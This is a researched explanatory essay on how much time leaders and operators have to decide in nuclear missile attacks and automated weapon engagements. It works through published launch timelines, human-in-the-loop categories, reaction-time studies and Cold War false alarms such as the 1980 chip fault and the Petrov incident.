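# Time to decide in nuclear crises and in automated warfare

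## What are decision windows and engagement times?

Decisions about how to respond to incoming missiles are made on very different time scales. The Japan Times (2017) described a scenario in which an aide wakes the president at 3 a.m. and an officer reports that Russia has launched 100 missiles, due to arrive in 30 minutes or less. Bruce Blair, a disarmament specialist and former missile launch officer, told the paper that the president would have at most ten minutes to decide whether to fire back. The time scale is much shorter for a ship's gun such as Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre cannon. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file, Phalanx can search for an anti-ship missile, track it, fire at it and check whether it is destroyed without a human operator.

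Something close to the first scene happened on 9 November 1979, when a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a report of a Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that he was about to ring Carter when the alarm proved false.

The president's ten minutes are a decision window, which is the time a person has between getting enough information to decide and the last moment at which the decision can still take effect. The gun has an engagement time, which is the time a weapon system takes from detecting a target to acting against it. One can be short while the other is long. For example, a captain may have hours to decide whether to leave the gun in automatic mode, though each engagement lasts only seconds.

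Research on self-driving cars uses a similar pair of terms. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) distinguishes the "takeover time" a driver needs to resume control from the "time budget" the car allows for it. Drivers are at risk when the takeover time exceeds the time budget, and the same comparison applies to anyone who has to approve or stop a weapon.

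### The window formula

The long-range missiles that matter most in the nuclear case are intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are launched from land, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). Early warning means the satellites, radars and staff that detect missile launches and judge whether an attack is under way. The first American warning radars of the early 1960s gave about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records. Satellites can detect a missile earlier in its flight. In the timeline in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), an infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust about a minute after launch.

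For a reply that has to leave before the warheads land, the window is what remains after two subtractions:

**window = time until impact − time to detect, assess and brief − time to transmit and carry out the order**

Time until impact here is counted from launch. In Blair's figures for a Russian attack, the first warheads land 27 minutes after launch at the earliest. The president's first briefing ends at minute 10, and sending the order, checking it and launching the whole ICBM salvo takes another 10 minutes. That leaves 27 − 10 − 10 = 7 minutes for the president to decide.

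The result is a small difference between larger numbers, so it is sensitive to every assumption. If each of the subtracted terms were two minutes longer, the seven minutes would become three. This probably accounts for some of the spread in published estimates. For a flight of about thirty minutes, Lewis gives the president two or three minutes at best in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, while Blair gives ten at most. Blair also expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets. The first subtraction would then take up the entire flight, leaving no window.

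In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) divide the process into three phases that correspond to the parts of the formula: assessing the situation, developing and evaluating courses of action, and directing the force. But they object to treating the phases as strictly sequential. Leaders would go back and forth between the first two as new information changed the options, so the point where "briefing" ends and "deciding" begins is partly a convention.

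A president can also have minutes left before impact and still have no decision window. On 3 October 1979 the Pentagon's command centre called Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, at 4 a.m. One of three West Coast radars had reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched ballistic missile would come down 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (the SIOP was the American nuclear war plan), Odom (1979) wrote that he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". No second radar confirmed the track, and the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) lists the episode as a false alarm. Odom added that the White House switchboard could have connected the president immediately, but that the data were too uncertain for a confident decision. Under the definition used here, the president would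 have had no decision window in those minutes, because the information needed to open one had not arrived.

The formula uses impact as the deadline because of the option to launch under attack, which means firing one's own missiles after an enemy launch is detected and before the warheads land. Many writers also call this launch on warning, and the National Security Archive notes that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two identically during the Cold War. Others use "launch on warning" only for firing on sensor evidence alone. The alternative is to ride out the attack, absorbing the strike and then deciding how to respond with the surviving forces. If a leader is ready to do that, the decision can come after impact, provided that someone with authority survives and can still reach the forces.

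The pressure to launch early depends on where a country keeps its weapons. Chambers and colleagues note that American submarines on patrol are hard to find and that bombers can move if warning comes soon enough, whereas an ICBM in a silo can only be fired or left where it is. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2019) argues that the pressure to decide quickly creates two dangers, responding to a false warning and failing to respond to a real attack. It proposes letting the president order a delayed response, which it calls "decide under attack". Chambers and colleagues would still keep the option to launch promptly as a deterrent, because an attacker who cannot count on hitting the missiles while they are still in their silos has less to gain by striking first.

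Some nuclear decision windows last longer than minutes. Chambers and colleagues use "constrained time window" for any period in which a leader may see a chance to achieve something with nuclear weapons before the situation worsens or the option disappears. After a limited nuclear strike in a regional war, that window might last hours or a few days, with no fixed deadline.

### In, on and out of the loop

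Whether a person has to approve an engagement is a separate question from how long it takes. Military writers describe the person's role by their place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The examples below come from *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015).

With a **human in the loop**, the system cannot attack a target until a person authorises the attack. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War is an example, because a submarine crew chose the ship before firing. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered itself towards the noise of the ship's propeller.

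With a **human on the loop**, the system can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In one mode, the American Patriot air-defence system engages incoming threats that meet pre-programmed criteria, and its operators can halt it. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such defensive systems.

With a **human out of the loop**, the system picks its own targets and nobody can monitor or halt the attack. Scharre and Horowitz found one operational loitering weapon of this type, the Israeli Harpy. It flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into an enemy radar when it finds one. The person who launches it knows what class of target it will hit, but not which particular radar.

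These labels describe a way of using a weapon, so more than one can apply to the same machine. An older U.S. Navy fact file describes Phalanx as automatic against missiles and aircraft but "man-in-the-loop" against threats such as small boats. The labels also have little to do with how sophisticated the machine is. A land mine is a simple mechanical device, but it goes off with no one in the loop.

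In nuclear policy, keeping a "human in the loop" has become a diplomatic commitment. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records statements from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan in favour of human control over nuclear use. It also finds no agreed definition or guideline on how AI may be used in nuclear operations. The statements it quotes concern who decides and set no minimum time for that person to do so.

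For defensive guns and missiles, time is the reason for moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Scharre and Horowitz argue that nobody could approve each shot fast enough to defend a ship or base against a rapid barrage. Whether that holds in a given case depends on how quickly people can act.

### How fast people are

People respond fastest when they expect a signal and have agreed beforehand on a single response to it. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports a test in which 1,469 adults in New Zealand pressed a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correction for equipment delays, about a fifth of a second. Noticing the target took an estimated 131 milliseconds of this, and moving the finger took most of the rest. Because the participants had practised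 and had no choice to make, a fifth of a second is a minimum and a poor guide to how fast someone could decide whether to shoot.

Once a person has to recognise a situation and choose a response, the time rises to seconds. Drivers taking over from an automated car are a good comparison because they too are supervising a machine, whether or not they are paying attention, and must suddenly intervene. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. They measure the time until the driver first deliberately uses the steering wheel or brake. The distribution has a long tail, so a time budget based on the average is too short for many slower drivers.

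People also need time to complete a task after their first response. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. The longest time to regain control was 21.2 seconds.

These driving figures give only an order of magnitude for air defence, because a driver looks at a familiar kind of road, while a weapons operator may have only symbols on a display. Even so, they help explain the case for defensive automation. An operator who needs three seconds per target needs half a minute to approve ten shots one after another, and longer if any target is hard to identify.

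Weighing unfamiliar evidence takes minutes or longer, according to figures from incidents and procedures rather than experiments. In March 1980, American sensors detected missile launches from a site in the Kurile Islands. Such launches were not unusual, but the possible impact points for one of the missiles included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so duty officers convened a threat conference. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the conference ended five minutes later, once it was clear that both missiles would come down in Kamchatka.

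Those five minutes are how long a practised staff with good sensors took to answer a question that more tracking data could settle. Some of that time was presumably spent waiting for the data rather than thinking. Blair's timeline gives warning teams less time. They must report a first level of confidence by the fourth minute after launch, about three minutes after the satellite detects it, but this deadline doesn't show how long a sound assessment takes. A president would also face harder questions that more radar data would not answer, including what the enemy intends and how it would react to each possible reply.

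### Pressure from physics and pressure from the organisation

A decision window can be short because of outside circumstances or because of choices made by the people in charge. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) makes this distinction when discussing decision-support systems, which are software that sorts information or recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person.

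In their terms, time is *inherently* scarce when something outside anyone's control sets the limit. Their example is nuclear early warning, where a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Time is scarce by *inducement* when commanders press their staff to keep up with a machine. Software produces recommendations faster than people can review them, so the reviewers become the bottleneck. Superiors then begin to judge them by how many they approve, and each recommendation gets less attention. Their example here is Israeli targeting in Gaza, which rests on press investigations with anonymous sources. They call the use of the systems "alleged", but the mechanism does not depend on that one case.

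Commanders can relieve induced pressure themselves by lowering a quota or adding reviewers. The only way to relieve inherent pressure is to change the other terms of the formula, and faster software is an obvious way to shorten the first, detection time. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that this would save time in practice. A system with an excellent test record can still be wrong about a critical warning, and its reasoning may be opaque, so someone has to check its output. If software cuts two minutes from detection and officers spend two minutes verifying the result, the president gains no time to decide. The chapter offers no measurements of how long the checking would take.

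A rough test for distinguishing inherent from induced time pressure is to ask what happens if the person waits. The pressure is inherent if a warhead lands, and induced if a unit falls short of its weekly target. Some cases fall in between. Amoroso and colleagues also describe armed forces that speed up their decisions because they fear a rival will be faster. Nothing physical forces them to do this, but a commander who slows down alone may suffer for it.

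The time available to decide on a nuclear launch also depends on both physics and policy. Physics fixes the flight time, but the need to respond before impact comes from the choice to keep missiles in silos and plan to fire them early. Officials have recognized this for decades. According to a Carter administration critique of launch under attack, published by the National Security Archive, a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but, as a matter of policy, should not have to.

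## How many minutes does a leader have in a nuclear attack?

The best-documented case is a Russian ICBM attack on the United States, for which published estimates of the president's decision time range from two to twelve minutes. Blair's 2019 timeline is the most useful starting point because it gives a beginning and an end for every step, which lets readers check other estimates against it.

### From launch to impact

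Blair's timeline begins when the Russian missiles lift off. Their engines burn for four to seven minutes, and an American satellite detects the heat about one minute after liftoff. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) identifies the satellite as part of the Space-Based Infrared System, which watches from high orbits that keep pace with the Earth's rotation. The data go straight to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, to Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the American nuclear forces, and to the command centre in the Pentagon. By minute 4 the warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America.

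If their confidence is medium or high, staff have until minute 9 to get the president and any advisers they can reach onto a call. The STRATCOM commander then takes about a minute to describe the attack, go through the possible responses and the civilian deaths each would cause in Russia, and recommend a response. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reports that in exercises and in real incidents involving North Korea and other countries, sometimes no advisers joined in time, which left the president alone with the commander.

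The president deliberates from minute 10 to minute 17. Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight sometime between minutes 10 and 15, so confirmation of the attack arrives while the president is already deciding how to respond. Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons* that warning staff compare two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radars, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. She adds that a president under this pressure might order a launch before the radar data arrives. Updates from briefers also take up some of the seven minutes, which leaves the president less time to think.

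At minute 17 the president tells the Pentagon war room which option to carry out, and officers there ask for a code that proves the president's identity. Between minutes 18 and 20 they send the launch order, which is about half as long as a tweet. Missile crews spend the next two minutes checking the order against their own codes, setting the targets and unlocking the missiles. The missiles then launch in a pre-programmed sequence that takes five minutes, and the last one leaves its silo at minute 27, just as the first Russian warheads arrive. These steps take 10 minutes in total, which is one of the two tens subtracted in the earlier sum, 27 − 10 − 10 = 7 minutes.

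Only the silo missiles have to meet this deadline. In the same timeline, American submarines begin firing at minutes 35 to 40, after Russian warheads have started to land, and bombers based in the United States release their weapons 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch. A slightly late decision would not lose all the silo missiles either. If 400 missiles launch at an even rate of 80 a minute, a president who takes nine minutes instead of seven leaves about 160 in the ground at minute 27. Some of those would probably still get away, because in Blair's timeline the Russian warheads arrive over three minutes.

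### Why the estimates differ

Lewis's estimate of two or three minutes implies that warning and launching take up 27 or 28 minutes of the flight, compared with 20 in Blair's timeline. The most likely reason for the difference is that Lewis requires more proof of an attack. He includes the time it takes to rule out a false alarm, while Blair has the president start deliberating at minute 10, when the radars may not have reported. If the president starts deliberating only once the radars have confirmed the attack, at minute 15 at the latest, Blair's figures give 27 − 15 − 10 = 2 minutes.

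Lewis's figure has also changed. A 2016 article by Lewis, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), has a "four-minute window" in its title. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the nonprofit that hosts his timeline, noted on an early version that it had not independently verified Lewis's material.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, reports that some analysts think the president would have "less than 10 minutes" to absorb the information, review the options and decide. That agrees with Blair's timeline, in which the briefing and deliberation together take eight minutes, from minute 9 to minute 17.

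The longest estimate, "at most twelve minutes", appears in an NTI brief by Andrew Brown, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. He took it from a 2012 report by Global Zero, the disarmament group that later published Blair's timeline. Brown allows only two minutes for launching an ICBM. Blair also used a short launch time in 2018, when he wrote that as many as 400 silo missiles could be launched less than five minutes after the president's order. Allowing five minutes for launch instead of ten gives 27 − 10 − 5 = 12. Most of the gap between Blair's 2018 and 2019 figures may come from the five-minute salvo, which takes as long as all the steps from the president's order to the first launch.

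Blair's estimates of the president's total time also varied. He told The Japan Times ten minutes, but said "roughly six" in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. His 2018 article gave six or less for certain high-threat situations. The variation is not surprising, since nobody has timed a real attack and much of the procedure is secret.

Specialists have disagreed about how long launching takes. In a declassified study published by the National Security Archive (2019), analysts at the contractor McDonnell Douglas allowed 11 minutes for the missile crews and another four for decoding and transmitting the order. Those 15 minutes would cut Blair's window to two minutes. Blair, who was on Minuteman launch duty in the early 1970s, told the Archive that launching took three minutes at most.

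Seven minutes is therefore a reasonable but rough middle figure for an ICBM attack. Most of the range comes from whether the president waits for radar confirmation and how long the missiles take to launch.

### Which steps people can hurry

Some of Blair's steps can be shortened or overlap. Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that officers normally bring in increasingly senior people before adding the president to the call. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably bring the president in at once. The briefing can take as little as 30 seconds, according to Blair, and war-room officers listening to the call can start preparing the order before the president has finished choosing. Knight-Boyle estimates that transmitting the order takes one minute. In his 2018 article, Blair gives the crews a little more than a minute for their checklist.

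If warning and briefing take five minutes instead of ten, and carrying out the order takes eight (half a minute for authentication, one for transmission, one and a half for the crews' checks and five for the salvo), the president has 27 − 5 − 8 = 14 minutes to decide, twice Blair's figure. But the window would then open at minute 5, and radar data would still arrive between minutes 10 and 15, so the president would have only satellite data for the first five to ten minutes.

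Radars can't detect a missile much sooner, because it has to climb into their view first. According to Knight-Boyle, they have a range of 3,000 miles and first detect an ICBM about ten minutes after launch, depending on the launch site.

Planners save the most time by writing the attack options years before any crisis. The president chooses from a "black book" that an aide carries, which staff simplified after Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense for a quick decision. According to people Knight-Boyle interviewed, STRATCOM can design a new strike fairly quickly if it uses a few weapons, but not if it uses hundreds. A president who wants to respond with a large strike in the minutes before impact can therefore choose only from the existing plans.

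### A missile from a submarine

Missiles fired from submarines near the American coast might arrive in about half the time of an ICBM, according to the Congressional Research Service, or roughly 15 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for a 15-minute flight and for a harder case of 12 minutes, first with Blair's step times and then with the hurried ones.

| Time until impact | Minutes left on Blair's step times (10 + 10) | Minutes left with hurried steps (5 + 8) |
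|---|---|---|
| ICBM, 27 minutes | 7 | 14 |
| SLBM, 15 minutes | none (5 short) | 2 |
| SLBM, 12 minutes | none (8 short) | none (1 short) |

Even if the president decided instantly, Blair's times for each step would put the last American ICBM launch at minute 20, five to eight minutes after the incoming warheads had landed.

That assumes the submarine's missiles are aimed at the silos, but an attacker might aim them at Washington instead. Blair (2014) describes declassified studies, obtained by the journalist Eric Schlosser, which concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. In such an attack, the order has to go out before impact, but American missiles can launch afterward. Blair's timeline allows three minutes for authentication and transmission, so a 15-minute flight leaves 15 − 10 − 3 = 2 minutes to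 decide and a 12-minute flight leaves none.

In 1981, Pentagon analysts considered a scenario with 3.5 minutes between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and the attacks on the command system. They found that "no combination of systems and procedure was fast enough" to assess the warning, make a decision and send the order in that time. According to the National Security Archive, fixing this was an important motive for the Reagan administration's spending on command systems. Today the Navy's E-6B, one type of airborne command post, can launch the Minuteman missiles if the launch centres on the ground are out of action, but somebody with authority must still survive to give the order.

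### Russia, China and South Asia

American ICBMs also need less than thirty minutes to reach Russia, so a Russian president would have about the same total time. The part left for deciding is harder to estimate. The National Security Archive calls Soviet nuclear strategy "largely undocumented", and most of its material on the subject concerns the last step, launching the missiles, which was short. American intelligence officials told Carter that as much as 70 percent of the Soviet ICBM force could be ready to launch in about three minutes. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, gives a similar time, a 90-second pause plus a 60-second launch cycle, for missiles that have just withstood a nuclear strike.

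Specialists disagree about whether Moscow planned to launch its missiles before incoming warheads hit. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as the warning systems improved. Podvig holds that the Soviet Union had no such posture. The Archive reads Vladimir Putin's remarks at a conference in October 2018 as strongly suggesting that Russia has one now. The Soviet Union also prepared to retaliate after impact, and a leader who trusts a system built for that has less reason to launch early. From 1985 it deployed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system of command missiles that would fly over the damage and broadcast the launch order to any surviving ICBMs.

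China long relied on a small nuclear force that would retaliate after absorbing a strike. In its annual reports on the Chinese military, the US Defense Department describes a shift towards "early warning counterstrike", in which China would detect an attack and fire back before the warheads landed. China has also built several hundred new silos. They are roughly 10,000 kilometres from the American ones, so a missile would take about half an hour to fly in either direction. The calculation of how long Chinese leaders would have to decide would then be much like Blair's, though the time China needs for each step is secret.

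India and Pakistan are so close together that a procedure as slow as the one in Blair's timeline would leave no time for a decision. A missile on its most efficient path over a distance *R* flies for about √(2*R*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. This ignores air resistance, the engine burn and the curve of the Earth. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 700 kilometres apart, which gives 378 seconds, or a little over six minutes. At that point in Blair's timeline, staff would still be trying to reach the president by phone.

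Launch under attack is therefore hardly an option for either country. Each has to depend on weapons that survive an attack or authorize subordinates in advance to launch. India's declared policy of not using nuclear weapons first suits these short distances, because retaliating after an attack doesn't require a decision within minutes. Pakistan has made no such pledge. A government that doubts its weapons would survive may feel pressure to use them before any missile is in the air, and no warning system can remove that pressure.

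### Do hypersonic weapons shorten the warning?

"Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound, and ICBM warheads have always been much faster than that. The newer hypersonic weapons are gliders, which a rocket carries up and releases to fly through the upper atmosphere, and cruise missiles with very fast engines. A glider on an ICBM-sized rocket produces the same heat at launch as an ICBM, so infrared satellites should detect it about as early. Air resistance slows the glider down, so it doesn't arrive sooner than an ICBM warhead over the same distance.

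Gliders shorten the warning from radars, which cannot detect objects below the horizon. A ballistic warhead 1,000 kilometres up is above the horizon for a radar more than 3,000 kilometres away, but a glider at 50 kilometres is above it only within about 800 kilometres. A glider travelling at five kilometres per second covers that distance in under three minutes, whereas in Blair's timeline the radars detect ballistic missiles 12 to 17 minutes before impact. A glider can also turn, which makes its target harder to predict.

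The common claim is therefore true of radar confirmation but not of the first satellite warning. A president willing to act on satellite data alone would have about as long to decide as before, but one who insists on a radar report would get it too late to launch any missiles from silos. When a hypersonic weapon arrives within a few minutes of launch, it is mostly because it was fired from nearby, and an ordinary short-range missile fired from there would also arrive within minutes.

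### A deadline that policy created

These time limits don't apply to a president who is prepared to ride out the attack. Blair wrote that retaliation could in theory take days or weeks, and that submarines can wait months for orders. American officials argued for decades about whether to plan on launching before impact.

As early as 1960, the planning board of the National Security Council questioned whether the United States should rely on a warning system to fire weapons that nobody could recall. The following year Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, assured a senator that fifteen minutes of warning was enough to assess an attack, hold a conference, send the order and launch the alert bombers and many of the missiles. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, doubts this, because the Atlas missiles of the time were cumbersome and could not be launched quickly unless crews already had them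 fuelled and on alert. McNamara himself seems to have disliked the idea of launching on warning. A witness recalled him furiously telling an Air Force general that the country would never do so while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

In the early 1970s, satellites raised the warning of an ICBM attack from fifteen minutes to nearly thirty, which changed the argument about launch under attack, the option of firing missiles before the incoming ones land. Records collected by the National Security Archive show that the option gained support, mainly as a deterrent. Harold Brown, later Carter's defence secretary, wrote in 1970 that it would make a Soviet attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". A version using only Minuteman missiles entered the American war plan on 1 October 1979, and planners added bombers and submarines in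 the 1980s.

Government officials continued to object. A 1978 Pentagon study accepted that the option might deter an attack but rejected it as a way of keeping the ICBM force effective. The study recognized that the president and every possible successor would have to know the warning systems thoroughly. If communications with the president failed, authority would have to pass within minutes to someone who was alive and properly briefed.

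Odom, the White House aide who had taken the 4 a.m. call about a missile off Oregon, wanted the new option cancelled. He thought the warning systems were not good enough to show that the ICBMs were under attack. He also found that many of the missiles launched under this option would hit "empty Soviet silos". If the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, explosions from the first strike would destroy many of the American warheads that followed.

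Odom's point about the targets is especially damaging because it holds even if the warning is genuine. The president would still have made the decision in seven minutes, partly to hit empty missile silos. The Archive found no sign that Odom's memo went further than Brzezinski.

Chambers and colleagues still defend the option to launch on warning as a deterrent. RAND analysts made the same argument in 1975, but they did not think the survival of the ICBMs was important enough to require such a launch. Under a similar Reagan directive, the United States was not to "rely on" launching on warning but was to leave Soviet planners very unsure about it. On this reasoning, most of the benefit comes from doubt in Moscow, which would remain even if a president privately meant to wait. The danger is that a president would actually launch on a mistaken warning.

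That separation works only if the president is free to wait. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, describing a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair calls this "jamming" the president and wrote in 2018 that nuclear exercises still featured it. In 2013 the Obama administration had told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it.

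Defenders of the option, whose views the Congressional Research Service summarises, reply that the president can always delay and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. The president does have a formal right to wait, but may find it hard to use that right after just waking up, with the most senior nuclear commander recommending a strike.

### When leaders had days

A leader can have days to decide when no missile is in flight, as in the Cuban missile crisis. On 16 October 1962, aides told Kennedy that a spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He announced a naval blockade on the 22nd, and Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles on the 28th. Kennedy was still under time pressure, because Soviet crews were working to make the sites operational.

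During the first of those days, Kennedy and his advisers leaned towards an air strike, then heard the objections and settled on the blockade. In a television interview that December, he said that if he had needed to act in the first 24 hours, he would probably not have chosen as prudently. Twenty-four hours is about 200 times as long as Blair's window.

During the same crisis, the Air Force was installing its first Minuteman missiles in Montana, the weapon that would later make decisions in minutes possible. On 26 October Eugene Zuckert, the secretary of the Air Force, wrote to Kennedy that all twenty missiles in the first group could be launched in thirty seconds once they were on normal alert.

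## What have minutes of delay achieved in nuclear false alarms?

Early-warning staff often see false signs of an attack, but few of these signs reach a leader. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted the conference calls American duty officers held to judge what the system had detected. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the officers held 3,703 routine calls and another 147, roughly one every four days, about detections that might have threatened North America. The two senators found only four occasions in 1979 and 1980 when staff moved up to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nobody had ever used the next level, which includes the president.

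One of the four was Odom's missile off Oregon, which turned out to be an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Two others were the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, which writers on nuclear risk often cite along with false alarms in Greenland in 1960, near Moscow in 1983 and off Norway in 1995.

### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960 a new radar station at Thule, in Greenland, sent NORAD a warning of a Soviet missile attack. The political scientist Nathan Orlando, quoted in RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, writes that the computer gave the attack a probability of 99.9 per cent. The radar had picked up echoes from the Moon as it rose over Norway. A radar pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, compared with about three hundredths of a second for a missile 3,000 miles away. Presumably the computer matched the late echoes to the wrong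 pulses.

According to Orlando, the station corrected its report before NORAD had briefed the president. The National Security Archive writes that staff quickly understood the report to be false, but doesn't say how long this took. Khrushchev was also in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, which made a Soviet attack seem unlikely. In a much-repeated version of the story, a senior NORAD officer asked where Khrushchev was before deciding what to believe.

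### Exercise data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, a mass Soviet missile attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD had been testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the live warning displays. Some accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, blame a technician for loading a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls that story a distortion, and NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

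The alarm lasted about six minutes, according to *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War*, a chronology by the physician Alan Phillips. In that time, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president or the defence secretary on board. Staff also contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that relations with Moscow were fairly calm, so officers were sceptical from the start. NORAD briefers later told Senator Hart much the same.

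It is less clear how far up the chain of command the alarm went. Accounts of the 1979 alarm usually include the call that woke Brzezinski, as does the National Security Archive's, which relies on a memoir by Robert Gates, later defence secretary. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates the call to 3 June 1980. A call that woke him fits the 1980 alarm better, because that one began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, while Phillips has the 1979 one starting at 8:50 a.m. The missile numbers Brzezinski was given, first about 250 and then 2,200, also fit 1980 better, because the fault that year put stray 2s on the screens. But Gates blames exercise tapes, a detail from the 1979 alarm, so he may have merged the two events.

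Whatever the date, in Gates's account Brzezinski believed that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski was already convinced that the United States had to hit back, but he waited for confirmation of the launch and the intended targets before calling the president. In a second call, he heard reports of a larger attack. In a third, one minute before he planned to call Carter, he learned that the other warning systems showed no launches.

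### A 46-cent chip, 1980

Hart and Goldwater reconstruct the alarm of 3 June 1980 almost step by step. At 2:26 a.m. a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC staff called NORAD, where nobody had any sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller ordered the bomber crews to start their engines anyway. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft. After a pause, the SAC display showed Soviet ICBMs. Later, submarine-launched missiles appeared on the Pentagon's display.

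Within minutes, staff at all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, and they gave the senators three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers on the screens followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the screens at different command posts showed different attacks. SAC and the Pentagon could check the first point quickly because they received data on submarine missiles straight from the satellites and a coastal radar, as well as through NORAD.

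Engineers concluded that the cause was a failed chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD checked the lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. NORAD's staff could not see this, because they had no display of what their equipment was transmitting. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests.

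The officer on duty at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference partly to end the confusion by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. Calling the conference also meant preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off as a standard precaution. The plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours. On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles appeared again. Some bomber crews started their engines again, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, notes that staff kept this alarm from escalating to a threat assessment conference.

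Afterwards NORAD changed the format of the test message. SAC also told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the crews. In effect, this made a rule of the check that staff had already made by telephone.

Bombers have only a few minutes to escape an attack. Hart and Goldwater thought the alerts prudent because crews who have started their engines can switch them off. But an adversary may notice the preparations. After the 1979 alarm, Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with one of their own. The National Security Archive quotes an unnamed defence official who would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

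### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

The most famous false alarm is also the hardest to document, because much of what people know about it comes from interviews that Petrov gave years later. Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the system showed first one and eventually five American ICBMs on their way. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) gives the usual account, in which Petrov doubted the warning and the satellites had mistaken sunlight for missile launches.

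Petrov gave several reasons for his doubt. Five missiles were too few for a first strike, the satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it, and the ground radars showed nothing. He told the BBC in 2013 that he had put the chances that the alarm was real at about even, and that he was sure it was false only 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened.

Writers disagree about what Petrov did in the meantime. In Orlando's account in RTVI, procedure required him to report the warning to his superiors, and he did nothing. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department institute, writes that he reported a malfunction to headquarters, and Petrov told the BBC the same. If he did, he made a judgement, possibly against his instructions, but he did not keep the alarm to himself. The usual accounts do not describe the alarm reaching Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, while it lasted.

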